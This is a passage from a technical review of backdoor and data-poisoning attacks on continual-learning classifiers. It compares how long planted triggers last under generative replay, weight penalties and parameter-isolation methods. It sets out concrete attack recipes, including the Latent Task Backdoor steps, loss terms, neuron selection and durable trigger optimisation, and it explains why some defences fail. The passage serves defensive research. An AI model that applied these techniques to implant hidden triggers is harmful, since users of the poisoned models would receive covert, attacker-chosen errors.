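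The damage from 1% poison is still surprising. In the fourth and fifth tasks, imitations of the first task should carry about 100 times as much weight in the loss as the mislabelled images. One possible explanation is that the imitations don't look enough like real images. The classifier could then learn the right answer for generated digits and the wrong one for real digits, as if being real were a trigger. Liu and Ditzler did not test this, but it fits the results for pairs of digits. Guessing between two digits would give 50% accuracy, so 8.9% means that the model could still tell the digits apart but had learned to swap their labels.

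They also tested whether four standard outlier filters could find the poison when it made up 1% of a task. Each filter could remove up to 5% of the data, so removing images at random would catch about 5% of the poison. On rotated 0s and 1s, the best filter caught 98.5% of the mislabelled images, while no filter caught more than 18.2% of the disguised ones. On CIFAR-10, the disguise offered little protection. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, caught 57.7% of the disguised images when it used features from inside the network, and 52.9% of the mislabelled ones. The other three filters caught less than 5% of the disguised images. The tests didn't measure how much accuracy a model would regain after training on the filtered data.

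### False memories under generative replay

Umer and Polikar (2021) suggested that generative replay has a "built-in" defence against an attacker who doesn't know it is in use, because the classifier keeps retraining on the generator's clean versions of old images. They report no test of that attacker, only of the adapted attack that hides framed first-task images in the data for later tasks.

DGR's accuracy on framed first-task images fell from 95.5% to 11.6% with 1% poison in each of the four later tasks of rotated digits. The accuracy of a distillation variant, which replays the old classifier's full set of probabilities, fell from 96.8% to 10.5%. Both final accuracies were about as low as EWC's under the unadapted attack.

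In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) then poisoned only the last task, again at 1%. The frame on the digit images was five pixels wide and raised pixel brightness by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | Setting | DGR, clean | DGR, attacked | With distillation, clean | With distillation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
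| Rotated digits | Domain-incremental | 95% | 11% | 97% | 11% |
| Pairs of digits | Domain-incremental | 96% | 46% | 98% | 45% |
| House numbers | Domain-incremental | 63% | 14% | 55% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Domain-incremental | 81% | 40% | 80% | 34% |
| Rotated digits | Class-incremental | 73% | 8% | 80% | 10% |
| Pairs of digits | Class-incremental | 84% | 43% | 95% | 44% |

The figures near 45% are consistent with a highly successful attack, because only one of the two classes in each pair carried the frame, and even a perfect backdoor would leave the other class correct. The reported attack success rate was 98% to 100% on house numbers and CIFAR-10. On rotated digits, EWC and SI fell from 88% to 10% and 14% respectively, so generative replay and regularisation did about equally badly.

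Both studies show that a very small amount of poisoned data can implant a backdoor in a model trained with generative replay. Neither shows how the generator handles the trigger, because no replay follows the last poisoned task. Poisoning four tasks had almost the same effect as poisoning one, but accuracy was so low in both cases that any extra effect would be hard to see.

### Does the generator filter poison or preserve it?

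A fixed and visible trigger can survive generation, as the white square did. Evidence from outside continual learning suggests that it can also become more common. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) added BadNets-style poison to the training data of diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. In one test, they put a trigger on 10% of the training images and labelled them "garbage truck". When they prompted the model for garbage trucks, 73.4% of the generated images contained the trigger.

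That figure should be compared with the trigger's original share of the images labelled "garbage truck", not with 10%. If the ten classes in the data were equally common, that share was about half, so it grew by a factor of about 1.5. At that rate, a few rounds of replay would spread the trigger to nearly every image with the label.

The same study also contains the best evidence for filtering. Pan and colleagues trained classifiers on either the poisoned data or the images that the poisoned diffusion model generated. These are the ASRs for ten classes of photographs:

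| Trigger | Poison | Trained on poisoned data | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixed pattern | 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
| First fixed pattern | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Second fixed pattern | 1% | 64.6% | 1.4% |
| Second fixed pattern | 5% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 1% | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| Slight warping of the image | 5% | 99.8% | 3.4% |

The protection lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 8 points. It was less reliable on a second dataset of 15 classes, where the attack success rate (ASR) for the second pattern was still 47.7% at a 1% poisoning rate.

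A generator can amplify triggers and still weaken the backdoor because a poisoned example has two parts, a trigger and a false label, and the generator can reproduce one without the other. At low doses, most of the triggered images from the diffusion model were correctly labeled, so training on them taught the classifier to ignore the trigger. Kang and colleagues describe the reverse, where the generator keeps the false label but loses the trigger, which removes the backdoor but causes forgetting. Poison is harmless only if the generator loses the false label, and finding no triggers in the generated images does not show that it has.

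It is unknown whether a faint but constant trigger, such as Umer and Polikar's frame, would survive in generated replay data. The effect of several rounds of copying is also unknown, because Pan and colleagues generated from each poisoned model only once and Kang and colleagues used a new generator for every task.

Attack research since 2025 has largely left these questions open. Pawlak and colleagues discuss the attack by Kang and colleagues but test only LwF and EWC. Sharshar and colleagues call generative replay conceptually related to their 2026 attack on stored examples but exclude it from their experiments. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning (2025)* proposes a way to give an attacker fine control over a generative model's output through its training data alone. The paper does not concern continual learning, but an attacker with that control might not have to rely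 on the generator's accidental errors.

### Poor results before any attack

Generative replay often performs badly on harder data even without an attack. Before testing their Latent Task Backdoor on DGR, Guo and colleagues measured its accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10 pairs, DGR averaged 59% and 64% with two different networks. Guessing would give 50%, and the other five methods scored between 79% and 91%. On scrambled digits, DGR averaged only 22% and 37%. Shin and colleagues had reported almost full accuracy on a similar test, so the implementation evidently matters a great deal.

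Such a weak model distorts both of the usual measures. A model that is right about 59% of the time on a two-class task could have an ASR of around 41% without any backdoor. Before the attack, Umer and Polikar's DGR model scored 63% on the first pair of house-number classes and 52% on the second. They did not attempt class-incremental tests on house numbers or CIFAR-10 because generative replay fails there.

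Forgetting is equally hard to measure when the model has little accuracy left to lose. In the CIFAR-10 test by Kang and colleagues, clean replay recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and poisoned replay left the model at 0%, the same as with no replay. The attack therefore cancelled the generator's protection, but a broken generator would have produced the same score.

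## How long a backdoor lasts under replay and under weight penalties

A backdoor from an early task is useful to an attacker only if it still works when the model is deployed, perhaps many tasks later. Experiments support two opposing expectations about whether it will. The first, which underlies the attacks by Umer and Polikar, is that a method good at keeping knowledge will also keep a backdoor. The second is that new tasks change the weights and the backdoor fades like any other old skill.

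### Backdoors that last and backdoors that fade

Zhong and colleagues found that a backdoor can last through later training on clean tasks. In one test, they put a trigger on 5% of the images in the first of ten tasks of scrambled digits and left the other nine clean. With deep generative replay (DGR), accuracy on triggered images from all the later tasks fell almost to zero. When they poisoned the last task instead, accuracy on triggered images from the earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. They argue that a model that learned a task before the attack still has clean knowledge to compete with the trigger, while a model that learned the trigger first keeps relying on it. DGR's generator may also help the backdoor last, because after they poisoned a task of 0s and 1s, it drew the trigger on its imitations of 2s and 3s as well.

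Guo and colleagues found the opposite with photographs. They planted three existing backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, using LwF and a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. Over the five tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 75% for BadNets, 74% for an attack whose trigger varies between images, and 73% for a clean-label attack. All three rates fell markedly from task to task. The averages understate this decline, because an ASR that fell steadily from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing, would also average 75%.

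These results don't necessarily conflict. The scrambled-digit tasks all share the same ten labels, so a model can give the attacker's label in any of them, and digits are much easier to retain than photographs. Zhong and colleagues also counted every error on a triggered image as a successful attack, even if the model didn't give the attacker's label.

How fast a backdoor fades also depends on how much later training changes the weights. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) planted a BadNets backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier and then fine-tuned it on a small set of clean signs. The ASR afterwards was 93.3% with a learning rate of 0.005 and 3.1% with a rate of 0.01. Doubling the learning rate may therefore remove a backdoor that would otherwise have survived, which makes it hard to compare persistence between studies that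 train differently.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the content of later training. Zhu and colleagues argue that a later task can remove a backdoor completely only if it is aligned with the backdoor, meaning roughly that the task changes what the model learned about the trigger. There is no particular reason to expect training on clean photographs of horses and cows to do that. On this view, ordinary tasks weaken a backdoor only when they happen to change the weights it uses.

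### Which weights stay put

EWC's penalty protects some weights far better than others. Suppose the new task alone would move a weight by a distance $d$, and the new task's loss has curvature $h$ along that weight. If $x$ is how far the weight actually moves, EWC minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h\,(x-d)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda F x^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{h}{h+\lambda F}\,d$$

where $F$ and $\lambda$ are again the weight's importance and the strength of the penalty. With $h$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, a weight with an importance of 0.01 moves 99% of the distance, and one with an importance of 9 moves 10% of it. A trigger that appears in only a few training images may depend largely on weights of low importance. An attacker who could store it in weights that clean images also need would get the penalty's protection for the backdoor.

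Replay has no such anchor. In ten runs, Guo and colleagues measured how far the weights of a small network moved while it learned five pairs of digits. For each layer, they added up the changes in the neurons from one task to the next, then combined the layers into a single figure. It was 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM, the replay method that uses its buffer to check each update. Changes in opposite directions cancel when added, so the figure measures only net drift. The largest changes were in the third hidden layer for EWC, the second for A-GEM and the first for LwF.

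Some neurons hardly change even under A-GEM, although these averages suggest that a backdoor would fade faster under A-GEM than under EWC. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and used EWC's Fisher measure of importance to pick 200 neurons that mattered to that task. Over the next four tasks, the weights of these neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. The tasks relied on largely separate neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two.

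A-GEM may keep important neurons stable, as EWC does, but by different means. Changing such a neuron plausibly raises the loss on stored examples, and A-GEM removes the part of an update that would raise that loss.

### Blind Task Backdoor and Latent Task Backdoor

Guo and colleagues built two attacks to resist fading. They require quite different access:

| | Blind Task Backdoor | Latent Task Backdoor |
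|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The code that computes the loss | All of the training on one task |
| Access to training data | None, because the code adds triggers as it runs | The data for that task |
| Training on later tasks | Runs the same tampered code | Clean data and clean code |
| Likely route | Code copied from a public repository | Pre-trained weights from a public repository |

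The Blind Task Backdoor adds a second term to the loss, so that the model minimises

$$L(\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,L(\theta(x^+),y^+)$$

where $x^+$ is a triggered image, $y^+$ is the attacker's label, and $\lambda$ is here the weight on the backdoor. The code also limits how much this combined loss may rise on any earlier task, with a tolerance of 5% in the experiments. The attack thus includes its own protection against forgetting and stays active through every task. Its success says little about whether EWC or replay would preserve a backdoor after the attacker has lost access.

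The Latent Task Backdoor is a better test, because the later tasks are clean. The ideal place for the trigger would be the neurons that change least over the whole sequence, but an attacker who controls one task can't observe that. Guo and colleagues use importance as a substitute, after finding that the stable neurons and the important ones largely overlap. The attack has four steps:

1. It estimates how much each neuron matters to the controlled task, using clean data.
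2. It takes roughly the top 2% as candidates.
3. It selects 70% of the candidates if the victim uses a regularisation method, or 90% if the victim uses replay.
4. It trains the model on triggered images with the false label, while adding a small fixed value to the weights of the selected neurons.

The loss in the last step is $L(\theta(x^+),y^+)+\max(0,\,L(\theta(x),y)-\varepsilon)$. Clean images add to it only when their own loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is set at a tenth of the backdoor loss. Training therefore concentrates on the trigger and uses the clean images only when the model starts to do worse on them.

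### Results for the two families

The main test used the Latent Task Backdoor, planted in the first task by adding a small square patch to 5% of the training images. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) first for a small convolutional neural network (CNN) and then for the ResNet18.

| Method | Family | Pairs of digits | Scrambled digits | CIFAR-10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | Regularisation | 95% / 93% | 93% / 93% | 91% / 90% |
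| EWC | Regularisation | 93% / 91% | 85% / 89% | 91% / 90% |
| LwF | Regularisation | 91% / 91% | 92% / 93% | 84% / 90% |
| DGR | Generative replay | 92% / 89% | 91% / 91% | 94% / 89% |
| A-GEM | Stored-example replay | 91% / 90% | 89% / 85% | 89% / 93% |

Guo and colleagues report averages of 90.6% for regularisation and 90.7% for replay on the CNN, and 90.8% and 89.4% on the ResNet18. The regularisation averages include XdG, which masks units for each task, but leaving it out changes neither average by more than half a point. Single results have margins of error of up to nine points, so there is no visible difference between the two families.

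When Guo and colleagues planted the backdoor in different tasks of the digit sequences, the attack success rate under EWC fell by an average of up to 2% with each new task on pairs of digits and 1.4% on scrambled digits. Under A-GEM it fell by about 0.8% on both. The backdoor therefore faded no faster under A-GEM than under EWC, although A-GEM's weights had drifted more than twice as far in the earlier test.

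The success rates are nearly equal partly because Guo and colleagues adjusted the attack for replay. They expected replay to disturb more neurons, so they altered 90% of the candidate neurons instead of 70%, or about 1.8% of all neurons instead of 1.4%. Their results show that an attacker who knows which family of methods the victim uses can reach nearly the same success rate against both. It remains untested whether one unmodified attack would do the same.

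The best evidence for the stable-neuron mechanism comes from a comparison under A-GEM. Across 20 runs on CIFAR-10, the loss on triggered images stayed low when the attacker used the stable neurons but rose sharply from the second task onwards when the attacker used random ones. This suggests that the choice of neurons matters under replay. Showing that the same mechanism also operates under weight penalties would require a matching comparison under EWC.

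The attack also worked with less regular triggers. A patch of random colours in random positions lowered the ASR by 5 points under LwF and 2 points under DGR, although Guo and colleagues added it to 15% of the images to compensate. For a physical trigger, they took 200 photographs with an orange ball in the scene, and the ASR was 86% under LwF and 82% under DGR.

The attack behind these figures requires control over the training of a whole task, including the loss and the weights. Supplying bad data would not be enough. Only two of the methods use replay, and neither mixes stored examples into the loss, as ordinary replay does. The ASRs also come without a clean model's rate to subtract. This matters most for DGR, whose accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 pairs was 52% with the CNN, little better than guessing. And if A-GEM's buffer kept some triggered images from the first task, its checks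 would also have protected the backdoor. The experiments don't separate that effect from that of the stable neurons.

Two details of the set-up are puzzling. The patch had pixel values of 0, but the corner pixels of an ordinary digit image are already 0, so the patch would be invisible on that scale. Since the model responded to it, the images were presumably rescaled or inverted. In the physical test, the model classified birds, cars and dogs as "cat". A model with a separate two-label head for each task could not do this for all three classes. Guo and colleagues describe their experiments as task-based, but this one may have used a different output layer.

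### When the model must choose among all classes

A backdoor persists more easily in the task-incremental setting, where the model chooses only among the classes of a given task. Suppose a triggered cat image gets a score of 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and after several more tasks it also gets a score of 6 for "truck". If the model is choosing only between cat and dog, it still answers "dog" and the attack succeeds. If it must choose among all the classes, it answers "truck" and the attack fails, even though the trigger has the same effect on the dog and cat scores as before.

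*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, rejects the stable-neuron assumption for class-incremental learning. It reports that the neurons most critical to a task do not remain stable, but that structure in the shallow layers, which process an image first, does. Its attack, PBTO, uses those layers in three stages.

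First, the attacker trains a substitute model on a sequence of stand-in tasks and saves its weights along the way, as a forecast of how the victim's weights might change. Then the attacker looks for one trigger that works on all the saved versions. With saved weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, trigger $\delta$ and target label $y^*$, this amounts to

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta_k),\,y^*\big)$$

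with a further aim of anchoring the trigger's internal representation in the shallow layers. Finally, the attacker hides a small number of triggered examples in the early training data. The final ASR stayed high on all the benchmarks, while the backdoors used for comparison declined substantially.

The Latent Task Backdoor uses weights that are expected to stay the same, while PBTO uses a trigger that should keep working as the weights change. PBTO also requires less of the attacker, who only has to poison data, not run the victim's training. But a trigger strong enough to fool a series of models might also fool one that was never poisoned, which would make it closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model.

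Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) addressed this problem directly in *Attack on Prompt*, for learners that adapt a pre-trained model through small sets of learned inputs called prompts. Their attacker supplies the data for one class, cannot change its labels and has no access to the model. The trigger is meant to make the model classify an image of any class as the supplied class, at any later point in training. They simulated both fixed and changing versions of the victim model to make the trigger durable, and adjusted the loss to keep the trigger from turning into adversarial noise. This is also a targeted attack in class-incremental learning that is meant to last, so describing PBTO as the first of its kind seems too broad.

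Tests on graphs provide some figures for the difference between the two settings. A graph is a set of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, and the model predicts each item's class. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted two attacks to graphs: the Latent Task Backdoor and P-Trojan, which comes from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026). P-Trojan makes the gradient on poisoned examples resemble the gradient on clean ones, so that later training is less likely to remove the backdoor. In language models, it kept over 99% of its effect through further fine-tuning.

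The table gives final ASRs on CoraFull, a dataset with 70 classes in 35 tasks. The attacker poisoned only the first task but could control all training on that task. PDGNNs and CaT-CGL are replay methods, and SSRM is a regularisation method.

| Backdoor | PDGNNs, task-incremental | CaT-CGL, task-incremental | SSRM, task-incremental | PDGNNs, class-incremental | CaT-CGL, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
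| Eight ordinary graph backdoors | 50–55% | 50–56% | 47–54% | 3% | 4–6% |
| Latent Task Backdoor | 83% | 85% | 78% | 3% | 5% |
| P-Trojan | 89% | 91% | 85% | 68% | 62% |
| BadGCL | 99% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 96% |

With two classes per task, the ordinary backdoors' success rates ended near chance. The Latent Task Backdoor did much better when the model was given the task identity, but otherwise did no better than the ordinary backdoors. This agrees with the PBTO paper's finding.

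This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the poisoned models had also lost much of their accuracy on clean data. In the class-incremental test, the PDGNNs model averaged 78% without poisoning, 39% with the Latent Task Backdoor, and 14% to 19% with the ordinary backdoors. A model that has forgotten this much may have lost the trigger for reasons unrelated to which neurons stayed stable. Adapting the attack from images to graphs could also have weakened it.

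An attacker who can intervene again in later tasks has less need for a durable backdoor. Gao and Liu proposed such an attack in *Red Alarm* (*Neural Networks*, 2025), which other researchers call CBACL, for controllable backdoor attack in continual learning. Li and colleagues describe it as more flexible than the Latent Task Backdoor because the attacker may intervene repeatedly. According to *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, it uses anchor features to cope with label shift, where the mix of labels changes between tasks. In that paper's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, CBACL's ASR was 1% under ER-ACE but 44% under DER++, both replay methods. A high ASR would not show that a backdoor had survived clean training, because the attacker may have renewed it in a recent task.

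### Whether the retention method is the cause

Li and colleagues call their main claim the "persistence paradox": the mechanisms that prevent forgetting can also stabilise a backdoor. Their attack, BadGCL, uses P-Trojan's principle of matching gradients and adds objectives specific to graphs. They back the claim with a bound on the backdoor's loss after later clean training. In simplified form it is

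$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_t)\ \le\ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_1)+\delta+\Phi+C\sum_i\|\Delta\theta_i\|+B\sum_i\|\Delta\theta_i\|^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the poisoned model after the first task, $\delta$ is how much its clean loss on that task may rise later, $\Phi$ is the initial gap between the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the weights at each later step. $B$ depends on how sharply the losses curve, and $C$ depends on the trigger and on how far the weights have moved. If the learner forgets little and its weights barely move, the backdoor's loss must stay low.

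The weak point of the theorem is its assumption that the weights change little in total. Replay does not hold the weights near their old values, as the drift under A-GEM shows, although Li and colleagues count it among the methods that keep the total change small. The bound may therefore guarantee very little for a replay method, though the trigger could still survive for reasons the theorem does not cover.

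The experiments fit the claim somewhat better. All ten of the other backdoors in the task-incremental tests ended up weaker under SSRM than under either replay method, on both CoraFull and a second dataset from Reddit. SSRM also forgot more of its clean tasks. On CoraFull, unpoisoned models forgot 3.0% under SSRM but only 0.8% and 0.6% under the replay methods. However, the three methods differ in many ways, and only one is from the regularisation family.

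The study by Pham and colleagues gives a reason for caution because it includes plain sequential training, which has no protection against forgetting. Their attacker trains the whole model before releasing it, first on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, then on clean images only. The second step imitates the fine-tuning that a victim might use to remove a backdoor, and the attacker can run it with plain sequential training, EWC or A-GEM. The victim then fine-tunes the released model on other clean images, without a continual learning method.

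The first step normally uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+e)$$

where $e$ is a small disturbance to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. At a minimum with curvature $h$, moving the weights by a distance $s$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}hs^2$. If $s$ is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 where it is 1. A backdoor in a flat region can therefore survive changes that would destroy it elsewhere. Stable neurons keep the distance small, whereas flatness makes the distance matter less.

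The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets backdoor after the victim fine-tunes the model at a learning rate of 0.01. ImageNet-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Attacker's second step | CIFAR-10, no SAM | Traffic signs, no SAM | Traffic signs, with SAM | ImageNet-10, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary backdoor) | 2% | 3% | – | – |
| Plain training | 23% | 43% | 100% | 70% |
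| EWC | 41% | 87% | 100% | 77% |
| A-GEM | 51% | 94% | 100% | 76% |

With SAM, plain training preserved the traffic-sign backdoor as completely as EWC or A-GEM did. EWC's penalty was therefore not needed to preserve it, which a test of EWC alone would not have shown. On ImageNet-10, EWC and A-GEM added only about six points over plain training.

The other results show that a retention method can help a backdoor last. Without SAM, EWC and A-GEM preserved much more of the backdoor than plain training did. On CIFAR-10 with SAM, the effect of EWC depended on the learning rate in the second step. At 0.005 or lower, both plain training and EWC kept the ASR at 100%. At 0.01, the ASR fell to 7% by the end of the second step under plain training but only to 82% under EWC. EWC also held back ordinary learning at that rate, with 85.3% accuracy on clean images compared with 89.8% under plain training.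 The 100% results may therefore hide an advantage for EWC and A-GEM in preserving the backdoor, because the ASR cannot go above 100%.

In these tests, the attacker applied EWC or A-GEM before release and the victim's fine-tuning introduced no new classes, so they did not test a continual learner under attack. They do compare networks with and without protection against forgetting, whereas the main results of Guo and colleagues and of Li and colleagues cover only learners with some protection. Guo and colleagues' ASRs of around 90% could come from the penalty and the replay, from the attacker's choice of neurons, or from later training too gentle to disturb those neurons. Testing an unprotected network with the same backdoor and training settings would help separate these explanations.

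## Networks that reserve and freeze weights for each task

Parameter isolation aims to prevent later training from changing what a network has learned, by freezing each task's weights when training on that task ends. Weight penalties and replay only limit such changes. With parameter isolation, a later attacker should be unable to make the network forget the task, and later clean training should be unable to remove a backdoor in it. Both predictions depend on what a method actually freezes.

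### Four ways to set weights aside

**PackNet.** Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, fit several tasks into one network by repeated pruning. For each new task, the program:

1. trains all the free weights, with the frozen weights of earlier tasks still switched on;
2. sorts the newly trained weights in each layer by size and sets the smallest 50% or 75% to zero;
3. retrains the rest, usually for half as many passes over the data, to recover the accuracy lost in pruning;
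4. freezes those weights and releases the zeroed ones to the next task.

A stored mask records which task first used each weight. For an input from task 2, the program switches off every weight that only later tasks use. Each task also has its own output layer.

**HAT.** Hard attention to the task, from Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, learns its masks during training and applies them to units instead of single weights. In layer $l$, task $t$ multiplies the unit outputs $h_l$ by

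$$a_l^t=\sigma(s\,e_l^t)$$

where $e_l^t$ holds one learned number per unit, $\sigma$ squashes its input to between 0 and 1, and $s$ is a large constant that pushes most values close to 0 or 1. For each unit, the program remembers the highest value $a$ in any task so far. In later tasks it multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by $1-\min(a_i,a_j)$. If earlier tasks used both units, the weight hardly moves. If they did not use one of them, the weight can change freely, and *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) explains why this is harmless: the old masks silence that unit anyway.

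**Progressive networks.** These leave the old network alone and add a new one, called a column, for each task. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, compute layer $\ell$ of the third column, for example, as

$$z_{3,\ell}=f\big(W z_{3,\ell-1}+V_1 z_{1,\ell-1}+V_2 z_{2,\ell-1}\big)$$

where $z_{k,\ell}$ is the output of layer $\ell$ in column $k$, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Only the new column's own weights $W$ and its lateral connections $V_1$ and $V_2$ are trainable. The connections run from old columns to the new one and never back.

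Context-dependent gating (XdG) assigns each task a subset of hidden units but doesn't freeze any weights. In *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) switched off a random 80% of the hidden units for each task and used the same selection in training and testing. Any later task shares about 20% of an earlier task's active units and 4% of its weights between the two hidden layers. Nine later tasks could therefore change about 31% of the earlier task's weights between these layers, and 99 later tasks could change about 98%. On scrambled digits, XdG alone averaged 97.1% accuracy after 10 tasks but 61.4% after 100. Adding EWC or SI raised the 100-task average to 95.4%.

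Even a tiny overlap between the units used for different tasks can lead to forgetting. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tested XdG on small recurrent networks. With 90% of the units off, two tasks shared only about 1.5 units on average. Later training still made the network's predictions for one system diverge in every run, and the network largely forgot another.

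### Why poisoning a later task should not erase an earlier one

The case for immunity to induced forgetting has four premises:

1. An old task's outputs depend only on the input and on the parts of the network that the task uses.
2. Poison in a later task can affect those outputs only by changing these parts during training.
3. The method stops later training from changing any of them.
4. At test time, the program gives each old input the old task's mask and output layer.

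The network's output for every old input therefore stays the same, whatever the later data contain. BrainWash's conflicting gradients would leave the old weights unchanged. The same reasoning applies to inputs with a trigger, so Umer and Polikar's attack, which poisons later tasks to make the model misclassify marked images from the first task, should also fail. The prediction holds on clean data. When Mallya and Lazebnik added tasks to PackNet, the error on earlier tasks did not change, whereas it kept rising under LwF.

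The third premise has to cover more than the weights. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's activation $a$ to $(a-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a running mean and standard deviation. If cat pictures give a unit an activation of 3, with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the rescaled value is 1. If a poisoned later task then raises $\mu$ to 4, the same pictures give −1, which the usual activation function turns into 0, although no weight has changed. Freezing weights doesn't prevent this, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ update whenever training images pass through the network.

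PackNet closes this route by fixing the averages, along with the normalisation's gain and bias, after the first task. Keeping separate copies for each task would also close it. Mallya and Lazebnik found that separate copies improved accuracy further, but they chose the simpler version. PackNet also fixes the biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input. This has little effect on accuracy, since giving each task its own biases changed the error on three image datasets by at most 0.1 percentage points.

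A classifier shared by all tasks is harder to protect. PackNet and HAT give each task a separate output layer, and *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, does the same. In class-incremental learning, the model has to choose among the classes of all tasks. Freezing can hold an old cat picture's score for "cat" at 5, but an attacker can add cat pictures labelled "horse" to a later task, which trains the new "horse" output to give them a score of 6. The model then classifies the old picture as "horse", even though everything the old task uses is unchanged.

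The fourth premise fails if the program picks the wrong mask. Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that their networks need a task label to choose a column, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes inferring the task from the input as difficult. PackNet cannot avoid the choice by running all its tasks in one pass, because the units respond differently under each mask. Without task labels, it needs a rule for comparing masks, and poisoned data in a new task might cause that rule to select the new task's mask for old inputs.

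HAT's protection is also incomplete, because its masks are only almost binary. Serrà and colleagues set $s$ to 400 at test time, so a unit with $e=0.01$ gets a value of 0.982. A weight between two such units still receives 1.8% of each update, so 5,000 updates in the same direction would move it as far as 90 unrestricted ones. They used plain gradient descent, but an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales updates by their recent size, could cancel much of the protection. An attacker might exploit these small updates with poison designed to push steadily in one direction, but would gain little from units whose values are much closer to 1.

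### Why later clean training should not remove a backdoor

The same reasoning applies to a task that was poisoned from the start:

1. When the poisoned task ends, its backdoor works through that task's weights, mask and output layer, along with any older weights it reads.
2. The method freezes all of these before the next task begins.
3. Later tasks train only other parts of the network.
4. A triggered input from the poisoned task still goes through that task's own mask and output layer.

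If the attack success rate (ASR) was 95% when the task ended, it should still be 95% after any number of clean tasks. A method that meets these conditions preserves both the backdoor and the accuracy on clean images, or neither, because freezing affects the outputs for triggered and clean images in the same way.

Freezing a poisoned task's weights would make the attacker's job easier. According to Pham and colleagues, fine-tuning removes backdoors mainly because networks forget, but later training can't change frozen weights. The attacker would not need to find stable neurons, as the Latent Task Backdoor does, because all of the task's weights become stable. An ordinary backdoor like BadNets, planted through the training data alone, might be enough. The objection in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, that the neurons most critical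 to a task do not stay stable, does not apply to frozen weights. In class-incremental learning, though, a new class could still outscore the attacker's label, just as it could outscore the correct one.

Before PackNet freezes a task's weights, it prunes them and retrains those that remain, which gives the developer one chance to intervene. Pruning could damage a backdoor that depends on small weights. Retraining would normally repair the damage because it uses the same poisoned data, but a developer who screened the data again before retraining might remove some of the backdoor.

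### What later tasks inherit

Freezing weights protects older tasks from newer ones but leaves newer tasks exposed to older ones. In PackNet, every later task must use all the weights that earlier tasks kept. If the first task is poisoned, the normalisation averages that PackNet freezes for all later tasks also come partly from poisoned images.

Suppose the poisoned task leaves behind a unit whose activation is 10 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A later, clean task on cows and horses gets a new output layer, which connects to this unit with small random weights, say 0.1 for "cow" and −0.2 for "horse". The loss gradient for each weight is proportional to the unit's activation, which is always 0 during clean training, so the gradient never changes these weights. When someone adds the trigger to a horse picture, the score for "cow" rises by 1 and the score for "horse" falls by 2,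 which may be enough to change the answer.

The random starting weights determined the direction of that shift, so this kind of contamination would tend to cause errors without letting the attacker choose the label. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step, would slowly remove the connections. PackNet also happens to provide some protection inside the network, where the free weights restart from zero. A free connection from a silent unit gets no gradient, so it stays at zero, but the frozen connections from the same unit remain active.

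Contamination would be more dangerous if the poisoned feature were also useful on clean inputs, because the new task's column would then learn to rely on it. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (November 2026) controls this reliance with an adjustable gate on the connections from each old column. Training moves the gate towards 1 if the old column lowers the new task's loss and towards 0 if it does not. A column with good visual features and a hidden backdoor would lower the loss on clean data, so its gate would open. The design passes on only a compressed version of the old features, which might or might not include the response to the trigger.

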